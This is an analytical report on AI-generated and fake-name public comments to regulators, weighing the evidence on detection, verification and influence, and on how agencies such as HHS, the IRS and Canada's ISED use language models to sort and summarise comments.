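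The FCC comments came mostly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. In the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, Pangram classified 131 of the 144 as fully human and found some sign of AI in the other 13, two of which it labelled "fully AI generated". With a false-alarm rate of 1%, Pangram would flag one or two of 144 human comments by chance, so both of those labels might be mistakes. The institute cautions that proceedings with few comments may be poor evidence about mass campaigns.

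One of the 13 was a long filing from Embratel TVSAT, a satellite company. Pangram divided it into 17 sections. The first seven, which included the company's arguments on foreign ownership and surety bonds, scored 4% or less. Most of the later sections, on more routine matters such as reporting requirements, scored above 50%. The institute suggests that lawyers wrote the substance and used AI for the formulaic parts. The scores alone cannot confirm this, because a detector might also mistake formulaic legal prose for generated text. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the institute's post from prompts by its president, Scott Wallsten, after his colleague Nathaniel Lovin had collected the filings and run the detector.

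The student aid comments came from a docket for a public hearing before the department drafted its rules. Lambert (2026), in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes (Student Financial Aid)*, reported the 30% figure for Originality.ai, which sells the detector. The company did not correct for false alarms, but correcting for them would change the figure little unless they were very common. If the detector caught 95% of generated comments, the corrected share would be 31% with a false-alarm rate of 1% and 28% with a rate of 5%.

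The company left out 417 of the 1,124 comments, all with fewer than 100 words. If people wrote all of those themselves, the flagged comments would make up 19% of the full set. The true share could be higher, since nobody tested the short ones.

Lambert's claim that AI was most common in comments on the most important policy questions is much weaker. She reports that 84% of flagged comments contained words related to eligibility, but gives no figure for human comments. Flagged comments were also longer, averaging 250 words compared with 185 for human ones, which could make them more likely to contain any given keyword.

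A high share of generated text does not by itself suggest a campaign. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, so a docket of letters from ordinary people might reach a similar level without an organiser. In the tobacco case, journalists could link the responses to a sponsor because they had found the sponsor's tool. None of the three measurements comes from a docket on AI policy, where commenters may use chatbots more than most people do, or refuse to use them on principle.

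### Checking who sent a comment

An agency has to look beyond a comment's text to know whether the name on it is genuine. Regulations.gov uses a CAPTCHA, which makes it harder for a simple program to file thousands of comments. The White House said in 2024 that officials were working on further checks at the point of submission. A CAPTCHA does not stop a contractor's employee from solving the puzzle and typing in someone else's name. It also does not cover comments sent by email, as those on the South Coast gas rules were.

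Email confirmation is a stronger check. The agency emails a link to the address on the comment and accepts the comment only if someone clicks it. This would have hindered the lead generators in the net neutrality case if they had used people's real addresses, because the links would have gone to people who had never heard of the campaign. But the companies could have entered addresses they controlled, since anyone can open an inbox under any name.

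Jensen recommends CAPTCHAs, verified email addresses and user accounts, but describes a "direct trade-off between access and assurance". Regulations.gov accepts anonymous comments, which matter to people such as a nurse who fears her employer. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the planner Kelly Hickler warns that fear of leaked data could discourage people from commenting, and suggests asking for a ZIP code instead. This would be a small burden on commenters, but marketing lists usually include ZIP codes, so someone using a list to submit comments under false names could supply them. The South Coast district is considering human verification for every submission.

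Metadata, the technical record of a submission's time, internet address and sometimes browser type, can reveal patterns without agencies having to ask commenters for more information. Jensen advises agencies to watch for sudden bursts of traffic, and South Coast staff examined metadata and language patterns before they contacted anyone. In New Mexico, investigators traced about 4,700 comments to 17 internet addresses. But hundreds of staff at one hospital may share an address, and a campaign can spread its submissions over many addresses, as Weiss did when the Medicaid site seemed to block him. Metadata, like shared wording, can point to a common source, but it cannot show whether the people named gave their consent.

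The most direct way to detect false names is to ask the people named as senders whether they sent the comments. In the South Coast check, three of the five people who replied (60%) denied sending the emails. With so few replies, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of denial runs from about 15% to 95%.

Even that interval is valid only if the five people who replied were typical of the roughly 175 whom staff had contacted. Denials could be too common among the replies, because someone who discovers that a stranger has used their name has a strong reason to answer, while someone who did send the email may ignore the question. Denials could also be too rare, because invented people and people whose email addresses no longer work never answer. If all 170 silent people had sent their emails, the share of false names would be 3 in 175, or about 2%. If none had, it would be 99%.

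Sending more emails would not solve this. To estimate a share near 50% to within five percentage points, an agency needs about 385 replies. At South Coast's response rate, that means contacting about 13,500 people, more than the number who submitted the published responses to the AI Action Plan. An agency would do better to choose 400 people at random and follow up with them by email, letter and phone. If 300 answered, the 100 who did not could change the share of false names among the 400 by at most 25 percentage points. That would leave a lot of uncertainty, but the agency could still distinguish a campaign with a few errors from one that invented most of its supporters.

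### What the auditors found at the IRS

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is prepared for mass and AI-written comments. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), released in July, covers a random sample of ten tax proposals. Four had received five comments or fewer, and the largest docket had 11,050. IRS officials pointed to two larger dockets from 2023, a proposal on digital assets with 44,821 comments and one on a tax credit for clean hydrogen with 29,989.

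The two dockets show why the tests need to differ. In the hydrogen docket, interest groups gave their members templates, which shingle matching can detect well. In the digital assets docket, some commenters disclosed that they used AI, and officials told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person even when the point is the same. Other commenters complained that AI-written submissions "spammed" the agency and would make their own concerns harder to hear. GAO did not estimate how many of the comments were AI-generated.

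The IRS has software, bought for lawsuits, that finds near-duplicate comments. The software helped staff with the digital assets docket, but the IRS has used it on only about five proposed rules, all of which it expected to defend in court. Officials sometimes find it less efficient than reading by hand because they must first upload the comments and set up accounts. They said in January 2026 that they had "no means for identifying" comments written with AI. Their handbook on writing regulations mentions neither AI nor mass campaigns, and they have no set number of comments that counts as a mass campaign.

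Officials said they had enough staff at the time of the two large dockets and that the volume of comments did not substantially change their timetable. GAO still recommended that the IRS adopt policies for identifying, documenting and handling mass comments, including those written with AI. Treasury disagreed, saying that its guidelines reflect extensive experience and are deliberately flexible. GAO replied that the handbook contains no specific guidance on the subject.

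GAO's case is strongest on duplicates, because the IRS already has a working tool that it seldom uses. GAO's case for identifying AI-written comments is weaker. It relied partly on advice ACUS gave in 2021, before chatbots were in everyday use, that agencies flag computer-generated comments. The IRS would need a detector, which would make the errors described above, and its lawyers say they must consider every unique comment whether or not AI wrote it. A flag could help staff choose which names to check, but they would still have to read the comments.

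## Whether the number of comments changes decisions

A flood of comments can do harm by swaying the decision or by burying other comments that officials need to read. The evidence on whether it sways decisions comes mostly from US federal agencies, and it suggests that the number of comments alone rarely changes what they decide. Researchers know much less about elected boards and legislators, who are freer to consider how many people take each side. Nearly all the studies cover environmental rules or federal rules in general, so applying their findings to AI policy is an inference.

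### How often agencies answer comments

*DOCKET*, the largest source on agencies' answers to comments, covers comments to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026 and aims to identify which ones the agencies answered. Agencies seldom cite a comment by number. They usually write that many commenters made a particular argument, then explain why the agency disagrees.

Software therefore had to link the responses to the comments. A language model extracted about 94,700 responses from final rules and 13.6 million claims from comments, with copies of a form letter grouped into one cluster. For each response, a search tool found the 500 claims closest in meaning. A smaller model scored each pair, and GPT-5 mini made the final decision on every pair that scored above a low threshold.

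This process linked about 18% of comments to a response. The share of clusters linked to a response was 27–87%, depending on the agency. The cluster figures come from samples of pairs that the search had already identified as similar, which probably raises them. Neither measure covers the FCC's 30.6 million comments, nearly three-quarters of the collection, because the researchers have not run the matching on them.

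The answer rate also depends heavily on which comments count. In the 558 dockets that the researchers used to test language models, it varied more than eightfold:

| Comments counted, with copies grouped | Share linked to a response |
|---|---|
| Those that made a point about a specific provision | 54.1% |
| Medium-length and long comments, without form letters | 17.0% |
| All comments | 6.5% |

This pattern fits the legal duty to answer only significant comments. It also helps explain why some groups get more answers. Legal questions were the main subject of 67% of law firms' comments, compared with 5% of individuals' comments, and an agency that ignores a legal objection risks losing in court.

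The researchers checked the software in several ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Share found of about 1,200 links already known from the FCC's net neutrality docket | 88% |
| Agreement between GPT-5 mini and a stronger model on 1,000 pairs | 92.9% |
| Links between responses and comments that a person judged correct | 8 of 10 |

The FCC result is encouraging, but that agency had, unusually, cited individual comments. Agreement between two models does not rule out shared mistakes. The human check is the most relevant test but also the smallest. The model was correct in 8 of 10 cases, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 94%, and the person could see the model's answer while judging it. The smaller model also performed very poorly at six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, though the researchers had few test examples from them. The 18% is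 a reasonable rough estimate, but small differences between agencies mean little.

### Being answered and being heeded

An agency can answer a comment without acting on it. It could tell the night nurse that it had considered her point about locked records and expected software makers to fix the problem. That would probably meet its legal duty. Acting on her comment would mean changing the rule, for example by letting staff log an override later in the shift.

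Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. As Tran and colleagues report, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy. An agency may therefore cite a trade association many times without adopting any of its suggestions.

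*DOCKET* also looked for changes to the rules' text. It sampled 1,000 cases in which a comment matched a provision that the agency had reworded or added after the proposal, and used GPT-5 mini to judge whether the final rule had borrowed the commenter's words. The model found borrowing in 10.8% of the cases with reworded provisions and 26% of those with new ones. In another 11.8% and 32%, respectively, it found that the agency had addressed the concern in its own words.

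These figures exclude provisions that agencies left unchanged, which made up about 49% of proposed provisions in dockets with both a proposal and a final rule. Agencies dropped another 43% and reworded only 8%. The 11–26% range therefore describes how often wording matched once an agency had decided to change something, not the share of comments whose wording agencies adopt. It also excludes commenters who succeeded in getting a provision dropped.

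Shared wording can also wrongly suggest that a comment changed a rule. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area of airspace, R-2511. A commenter noted that it would be active on fewer than 36 days a year and argued that a temporary flight restriction would suit pilots better. The final rule capped use at 36 days, and the researchers list this as one of their strongest examples of borrowing. But the commenter was describing the planned use, so the number may have come from the government, and the agency does not appear to have adopted the temporary flight restriction.

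A human reviewer checked 51 cases that the model had labelled as borrowing and agreed with 80% of the labels. The reviewer also saw borrowing in most of 19 cases that the model had labelled differently. The researchers conclude that the model does not exaggerate borrowing. But the reviewer saw the shared words highlighted, which may have made the reviewer too quick to see borrowing.

Whether an agency changes a rule also depends on what commenters ask for. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer language succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the substance. On this evidence, the nurse would have a better chance of getting the agency to define "override" than of getting an exception.

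Officials' own accounts are consistent with this. Tran and colleagues cite a survey by Topazian, McGinty and Hearne of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. The survey is useful evidence of what regulators look for but weaker evidence of what changed their decisions, because regulators who know the law requires them to weigh arguments have good reason to say they did.

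### Whether bigger campaigns get more

*Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (2021), published in The Regulatory Review, argues that 50,000 identical submissions are in most cases no different from one with the same content, and calls counting comments "a terrible way" of aggregating preferences. That is a view about how agencies should behave. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), a working paper by Steven Balla and colleagues, examines how EPA handled more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at its rules between 2012 and 2016. EPA responded to the vast majority of the campaigns, but the final rules had little in common with what the campaigns wanted.

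One of the researchers gave figures in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019). They compare 720 campaigns with 417 comments that companies and organisations wrote themselves:

| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| EPA acknowledged them | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references in EPA's responses | 3 | 14 |
| Consistency between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

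The researchers measured consistency on five features of each rule, such as which businesses it covered and when it took effect. The version published in 2020, which covers 22 rules, found that EPA was more likely to refer to organisations' own comments than to form letters.

The gap in the last row may not be due to the form of the comments. Advocates' campaigns mostly demanded stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter requirements or later deadlines, which EPA may have found easier to grant. The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of a campaign's size, because it counted each campaign once. The median campaign had 408 submissions, and two had more than 500,000.

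*Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure on agencies, compares the number of people a campaign mobilised with whether its sponsors got the policy they wanted. It found little evidence that mass campaigns directly made the coalitions behind them more successful. The study treats form letters as one part of a wider lobbying effort, since the same environmental group may have its lawyers file a long technical comment while its digital team collects signatures.

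The paper did find signs that pressure campaigns may influence rules indirectly, through Congress. Members of Congress were more likely to intervene in a rulemaking when advocacy groups mobilised the public, and coalitions succeeded more often when more members supported them. But members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, whereas public interest groups run most pressure campaigns. A campaign may therefore prompt members to intervene on behalf of the other side.

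These studies mainly concern real supporters sending form letters. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* reported no evidence that fake and computer-generated comments had caused widespread harm to the substance of rules. That finding dates from before chatbots let campaigns word every letter differently. Staff might mistake thousands of varied letters for independent agreement, and none of these studies tests how staff would react to them.

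### Why correlations do not prove influence

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) ran the most detailed test of whether comments are associated with changes to proposed rules. They divided EPA rules into obligations, such as a single deadline or reporting duty, and used a language model to match comments to each obligation. Their main sample contained 70,075 comments and 12,243 proposed obligations. EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five comments addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others.

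Part of that 17.5-point gap seems to exist because rules that attract many comments also change more overall, so the gap is not clear evidence that comments influence decisions. Within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for heavily discussed obligations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, which is consistent with either no effect or a large one.

Controversial rules also face other pressures. Companies meet officials before a proposal appears, the White House reviews the draft, and opponents threaten to sue. Any of these could cause a revision that a comment also requested. Staff may have already planned the change, or a group may have launched its campaign because it expected to win. *Policy Influence* acknowledges that this last possibility makes its results hard to interpret.

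It made no clear difference whether comments opposed or supported an obligation. EPA revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opposing comment and 68.3% of those with at least one supporting comment. If officials were counting votes, opposition should have led to more revisions than support. The comparison is rough because an obligation with both kinds of comment appears in both groups. Still, there is no sign in Fan and Yao's results that near-identical letters drove the changes. About a third of the matched comments belonged to groups of such letters, and counting each group once did not shrink the 17.5-point gap.

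The software matched comments to only 684 of the obligations, so at least 89% of the revised obligations changed without a matching comment. This probably understates the role of comments, because the software could analyse only about a third of the comments in these high-profile dockets. Many of the rest were attachments, which organisations often use for their detailed arguments. Fan and Yao did not measure how many relevant comments their matching missed.

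A weak correlation does not prove that comments have no influence either. Suppose the vendors in the night nurse's example organise 10,000 letters asking an agency to keep a weak rule as proposed. If the letters deter officials from strengthening it, the rule stays the same, and a study that looks for revisions will find no influence. Groups may also save their largest campaigns for rules they expect to lose, which would make campaigns look less effective than they are.

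*DOCKET* also has a gap on AI policy. It looks for responses in final rules, so it has nothing to link when a request for information ends in a report or a plan.

### Staff, boards and legislators

Career staff at a federal agency have to justify a rule from the record, and majority opposition alone is not a legal basis for changing it. *Policy Influence* quotes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which accepted that a rough count of comments for and against "may provide insight as to public interest" in a topic but said it still had to decide on the facts and the law. A count can therefore help staff decide which issues to examine.

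Members of a local board or a legislature vote, often without having to justify the vote to a court as an agency must justify a rule, and many of them need to win elections. An elected official who receives 20,000 emails may reasonably treat them as a warning about the next election, even if they all make the same argument. A false name does more damage to that official than to staff who are answering arguments, because the official is relying on the number of people who wrote.

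The number of comments can affect decisions at agencies as well as in elected bodies. Political appointees lead federal agencies, and *Policy Influence* notes that public pressure can bring more of them into a decision. A count can also matter legally, as in the New Mexico air permit case. Legislators, for their part, do not always follow the larger number. Washington State's legislature passed its income tax despite the large number of sign-ins against it.

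The number of comments could matter more in some AI decisions than in others. A federal agency writing binding requirements for hospital software would have to respond to commenters' arguments, while a city council voting on a data centre could go by the number of emails it receives. Officials handling a request for information (RFI) don't have to respond to commenters, so they have more freedom to be swayed by volume.

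### What would show that a flood decided a vote

The South Coast gas-appliance vote is the best available case for studying whether the number of comments changes decisions. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5 after receiving more than 20,000 opposing emails. If a tied vote fails, the emails changed the outcome only if at least two of the seven members who voted no would otherwise have voted yes.

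Showing that the emails changed votes would require evidence of how those members leaned before the emails arrived, such as earlier committee votes, public remarks or notes of meetings with staff. If a member had always opposed the rules, the emails would not explain his vote. If a member switched, it would matter when he did so and what else happened in the same weeks. Board members cited costs and the electricity grid, concerns that manufacturers or property owners could have raised with them in person.

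Records of who received which emails could help. If members who received many were more likely to switch than similar members who received few, that would suggest the emails had influence, though 12 votes are too few for a firm conclusion. Statements at the meeting could also help. A member who said "thousands of my constituents have written" would be giving the number as a reason, but one who discussed only the grid might have been moved by either the number of emails or concern about the grid.

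To better test the general effect, researchers could give local officials the same staff report with different numbers of opposing emails and compare how they voted. This would show whether the number of emails affects how officials like the South Coast board members vote, but not whether it affected the board's vote in June 2025.

Even if it were proven that the emails changed two votes, their senders would still be unknown. If most of the people named had agreed to take part, the campaign would have been effective but ordinary lobbying. The number of false names is still unknown, so nobody can yet say whether the board was responding to residents.

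### Totals in the news

Comment totals can also influence people who never read the docket. SEJ's *Critics Hear E.P.A.'s Voice in 'Public Comments'*, a news report on a major clean water rule, describes EPA administrator Gina McCarthy telling a Senate committee that the agency had received more than one million comments and that nearly 90% favoured its proposal. According to the report, McCarthy was expected to cite the comments to justify the final rule. EPA still needed reasons that would satisfy a court, but it could use the total to defend its proposal to senators.

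The broadband companies hoped for something similar in 2017 when they paid for a campaign to generate "volume and intellectual cover". The FCC's chairman already favoured repeal, so the comments only had to make it look popular. A large number of comments could likewise help a politician defend an AI policy, since few people who hear the number will ask how many were copies.

Reporters can spread a false total without any official's help, as they did with the White House budget office's grants proposal. Nobody has shown that the error affected the rule. But *Policy Influence* found that members of Congress become more involved when they see public pressure, so a wrong number in the news could draw them in just as a correct one could, and the correction may reach fewer of them.

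## How governments use language models to read comments

If agencies respond more to arguments than to the number of comments, a comment's influence depends on someone finding its argument. The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors once did this by photocopying comments, clipping out passages and sorting the clippings into categories.

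Software took over some of the comment sorting before chatbots existed. The US Department of Health and Human Services tested a tool that could either learn categories from examples or create its own, according to its *Increasing Efficiency in Rule Making with Natural Language Processing*. The CDO Council, a group of federal data officials, ran a pilot that grouped comments by subject and flagged similar ones. Its *Implementing Federal-Wide Comment Analysis Tools* (2021) concluded that such software could help agencies review and answer millions of comments a year. Language models now also do work that used to need a writer, such as summarising hundreds of comments or drafting the agency's reply.

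### The steps from docket to draft reply

Few agencies automate every step, and the order varies, but a full sequence looks like this:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What staff can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Web-form entries, emails, PDFs, scans, spreadsheets | Plain text with each comment's number | The original files, if they open them |
| Removing duplicates | All the text | One copy of each letter and a count | The copy, and individual additions if the software shows them |
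| Extracting claims | Each remaining comment | Separate points, often with quotations | The points and quotations |
| Assigning stance and theme | Each comment or point | Labels | A spreadsheet they can filter |
| Summarising | Everything under one theme | A short piece of prose | The summary and the spreadsheet behind it |
| Drafting responses | The summary and the agency's position | A proposed reply | The draft, and a log if the software keeps one |

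Software must first collect comments and convert them into usable text, and later steps can't recover anything it misses. SmartReview, a system from the research contractor RTI International, automatically collects comments from Regulations.gov. Conversion is now quick. A Microsoft employee turned more than 10,000 comments on the AI Action Plan from PDFs into structured summaries in a few hours. However, when the AI company Imbue used a language model to analyse individuals' comments on a federal inquiry into AI accountability, it found that the model had trouble with comments that used graphics or a language other than English. If a commenter writes "see attached" and attaches a photograph, a system that processes only text will miss what the photograph shows.

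*Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a warning that models can consider only a limited amount of text at once and may struggle with long records. Newer models accept much longer texts, but a system may still split a 200-page filing into pieces to save money or improve accuracy. A sentence such as "the same applies in intensive care" means little if the sentence before it is in another piece.

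Removing duplicates with MinHash or a similar method saves the most reading when a campaign uses a template. Reviewers will see a sentence that one sender added only if the software highlights the differences between copies.

The next step is to divide each letter into separate points, which specialists in environmental reviews call "bracketing". The National Environmental Policy Act requires US agencies to carry out these reviews before approving projects such as a transmission line across public land. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested whether language models could bracket comments and sort them into categories. Their report gives one example of a model succeeding and one of it failing, which is not enough to show how often either happens.

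CommentNEPA, a tool from the same laboratory, breaks the work into smaller tasks. In a presentation, PNNL contrasts this with using a single prompt to identify the comments and put them in a table. CommentNEPA first summarises a letter, then extracts the writer's concerns with quotations, and finally assigns each concern to a category. The model also generates several prompts for each task and chooses the best, using feedback from specialists. The system stores every input and output so that staff can audit them.

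Quotations are a useful safeguard because staff can check them against the original letter, but this check covers only the entries the tool produced. If the tool skips the nurse's sentence about the locked record, staff will find the omission only if they read her letter.

Agencies can give the software a list of themes or let it find its own. HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* describes a pilot on a proposed rule for Head Start, the federal preschool programme for children from low-income families. A language model labelled passages by topic, sentiment and intent, such as whether the writer was asking a question or making a suggestion, and policy experts chose most of the topics in advance. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, instead developed a tool that groups similar comments, according to HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic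 Modeling*. With a fixed list, an agency can miss a problem that the experts did not foresee, unless staff read whatever the model labels "other". Grouping can reveal an unexpected subject, but usually only if several people mention it.

Stance can be a misleading label too. HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments* reports that the CDC first measured the sentiment of comments on a foreign quarantine rule it published in July 2023, and then used generative AI to classify their stance. Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text, so a comment that says "I am furious that this rule took so long" has a negative sentiment even though its writer supports the rule. A stance label would record that support. Lee's (2026) Bloomberg article, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, lists the CDC's categories as support, oppose and neutral. A nurse who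 supports the logging rule but wants an exception for resuscitation would probably be labeled "support", which adds one to a total that has little legal weight. The intent label from the Head Start pilot would help her more, because it would mark her comment as a suggestion.

Some systems also rank comments. SmartReview starts with those most likely to be relevant to the proposed policy. Ranking helps staff who will read everything, but if they run out of time, they never see the lowest-ranked comments. Labels could also help officials exclude views deliberately. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights raised this concern on the same panel as Coglianese, Government Executive reported. Government staff had asked ChatGPT in 2025 whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes, and Walter warned that officials could as easily ignore every comment that mentions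 race or gender. He did not cite a case of this happening to public comments.

For each topic, the Head Start system gave staff a spreadsheet of labelled passages and a draft summary in Word. Staff from the Office of Head Start reviewed the comments by topic and revised the summaries. This division of work is sensible if staff use the spreadsheet, because an official who edits only the Word file sees only the points in the model's draft. Any one-page summary of 400 passages leaves most of them out, but someone who writes it by hand has read all 400 and may remember an unusual one.

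Software can also draft the agency's replies. Abt Global advertises that its *CommentCounts* tool drafts responses in the agency's voice and logs each classification, decision and reviewer action with a timestamp. The log would help an agency show that a named person approved a reply, but it could not show that the person had read the comment.

Losses compound from step to step. If extracting, labelling and summarising each preserved 95% of the points that reached them, only about 86% would survive all three. Staff would have to go back to the letters to recover the rest, which is the work that agencies bought the software to avoid.

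### What agencies report using

A 2022 federal law requires agencies to publish inventories of their current and planned uses of AI. Government Executive (2026) found that summarising text was a common use in the 2025 inventories. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that agencies are developing tools to sort and categorise comments. The table combines inventories with press reports, contractors' descriptions and the GAO audit discussed earlier.

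| Agency | What the software does with comments | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HHS, Office of Head Start | Labels passages and drafts summaries | Ended February 2024 |
| HHS, CDC | Groups similar comments | Listed as in development |
| HHS, CDC | Classifies commenters as for, against or neutral | In use, August 2026 |
| HHS, Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services | A contractor's tool would analyse comments on health insurance policies | Listed as under consideration |
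| Department of Transportation | Categorises comments and detects sentiment | In use, August 2026 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Helps staff review and organise comments | Built by a contractor, Cadmus |
| Internal Revenue Service | Finds near-duplicates | Used on about five rules |

The Internal Revenue Service software only matches text, and the CDC's tool groups comments for people to read. According to the tool's inventory entry, staff manually review every comment and the law requires them to. Section 553 does not mention manual review, so another agency could interpret its duty differently.

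Agencies have published much more about the time these tools might save than about their errors. The inventory entries for the Head Start pilot and the CDC's grouping tool contain no error rates. The Head Start entry lists the benefit as better "baseline information" for faster work on the final rule, but gives no figure for it. According to HHS's *Review Regulatory Comments*, the Medicare and Medicaid agency expected a tool to cut the time and resources needed for review by 25%, but had not yet decided to use it.

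The contractor ICF says in *Streamline public comment analysis* that its comment-management software, CommentWorks, has handled more than 20 million comments for over 35 agencies and analysed over 20% of the comments posted to Regulations.gov. By Marcum and Paine's count, 20% would be about 4 million, so most of the 20 million probably came from other systems or were copies that agencies did not post. CommentWorks now uses AI to remove duplicates, find major themes, check quality and help write summaries. ICF advertises the results as ready to go into rulemaking documents, but its product page includes no test of how often the themes or summaries are wrong.

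Vendors may also exaggerate the work that their products replace. Cadmus' *Artificial Intelligence for Processing Public Comments* (2026) says that an EPA proposal on PFAS (a group of long-lasting chemicals) in drinking water drew about 1,700 unique submissions, each requiring "weeks" of review, categorisation and response. If each took even one week of one person's time, the total would be more than 30 years. Cadmus may mean that each submission spends weeks in the process, mostly waiting. According to Cadmus' *Solution Highlights*, the system the company built for EPA keeps a full record of decisions and leaves the judgement to people.

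In May 2025 the British government announced that Consult, software built by its own AI team, had analysed more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures and found nearly the same themes as officials had. This is encouraging evidence that Consult can identify common arguments, but much weaker evidence that it can catch points only one person made, because missing a few of those would hardly affect the overall match. The consultation was also not about AI policy.

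The US Department of Transportation has some of the most ambitious plans. Its 2026–27 strategy, *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, includes "AI-assisted rulemaking" that analyses technical data and public feedback. Lee reports that the department categorises comments with agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps without a separate instruction for each. Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026) reports that the deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said in July 2026 that AI could help the department digest, understand and respond to the tens of thousands of comments it receives on complicated rules.

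The department also plans to use Google's Gemini to draft the rules. According to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and it has already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. Skerry reports that one employee predicted rule writers would be left only with proofreading Gemini's work. If that happened, the people checking a model's summaries of comments might no longer know the subject well enough to notice omissions.

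SweetREX, a tool planned for the Trump administration's effort to cut regulations, could automate even more of the process. According to Public Citizen, it could identify rules to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule, with each agency deciding how much human oversight to apply. Public Citizen, which opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, describes what the tool could do but does not show that an agency has handled a docket this way. Treasury has separately reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents.

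People who comment on a US rule usually cannot find out whether a model processed what they wrote. Dooling argues in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that inventories list tools, but agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings. In October 2025 a student advocacy group sued the Education Department to make it disclose how much it had used AI in rulemaking. Skerry says the department appears to have used AI to review and answer comments, but relies on the group's account.

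### Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

Canada is the clearest example of a government using language models to read comments on AI policy, because it disclosed doing so. From 1 to 31 October 2025, its innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public for ideas for a new national AI strategy. The online form had 26 questions under eight headings, such as research and talent, commercialisation, and safety and public trust. More than 11,300 people and organisations took part, the most in any ISED consultation, and 83% responded as individuals. Participants gave over 64,600 answers, an average of almost six each.

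According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (February 2026), SimpleSurvey, a survey tool, first analysed the answers for sentiment, keywords and topics. The ministry also built a "classification pipeline" from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The pipeline cleaned the answers, classified them by question, heading and sentiment, and sorted them into themes and subthemes. ISED used the same approach on 32 reports from a task force that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, had appointed.

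People reviewed the work at several stages. ISED says they checked that the categories were sensible and that the system had at least a 90% success rate in sorting answers into specific "intents", but it does not define success. If 90% is the share of answers that the models put in the right category, they could have misfiled up to about 6,460 answers. The figure could instead mean that the models found some category for 90% of the answers, which would not show how many of those categories were right. ISED also does not say how many answers the reviewers read, or whether they chose them at random.

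ISED then used the pipeline's output to write the published summary, paraphrasing some of it and copying some directly. The paragraph disclosing this appears twice in a row with slightly different wording, which suggests careless editing but is not evidence that the analysis was wrong.

The summary also mentions that outside research experts suggested using the task force reports to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". This might help the models recognise a rare, valuable comment if an expert had raised the same issue. It would help less with a hospital worker's comment about a problem that no expert on the task force had met. ISED does not say which minority opinions the search found.

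Nor does ISED describe any check for copied, generated or falsely attributed answers, though there is no public evidence that a campaign sent any.

The four companies whose models ISED used all have a commercial interest in Canada's AI policy, and Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, sat on the task force whose reports the pipeline analysed. Nobody has shown that these connections affected the results. ISED could have tested for an effect by checking whether each company's model classified criticism of that company differently than the other three models did.

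### The dispute over ISED's summary

The main complaint about the summary is that it gives many findings but few numbers. It says that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract, retain and develop top AI talent, but *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, published by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, pointed out that readers cannot tell how many respondents held this view. The article found the same problem with the summary's statements about environmental harm, privacy and job losses.

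Even with a count, the finding about talent would not have been very informative, because one of the consultation's questions was "What efforts are needed to attract, develop and retain top AI talent". Anyone who answered it directly would have discussed those goals. A model that summarises such answers correctly will report the ministry's priority as the public's. Human analysts could make the same mistake, but it is easy to overlook when a pipeline sorts answers by question.

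In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Attard-Frost listed other details ISED had left out, including its prompts, classification criteria, thresholds and procedures for human review. Respondents could not opt out of having language models process their answers, and ISED did not say whether any personal information went abroad. Three of the four models came from American companies, although ISED had presented the project as an example of "Canadian-centred AI adoption". Attard-Frost accepts that automation has a place in large consultations but wants a method outsiders can check.

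Attard-Frost's most important objection is that the summary "flattens nuance and political complexity into a false consensus". It calls for strong regulation in some places and for streamlined rules and rapid adoption in others, but does not give the number of people who wanted each. ISED did acknowledge that people were divided between optimism about AI and scepticism about its risks. But a minister could not tell from the summary which side was larger, or whether the same people wanted both strong regulation and rapid adoption.

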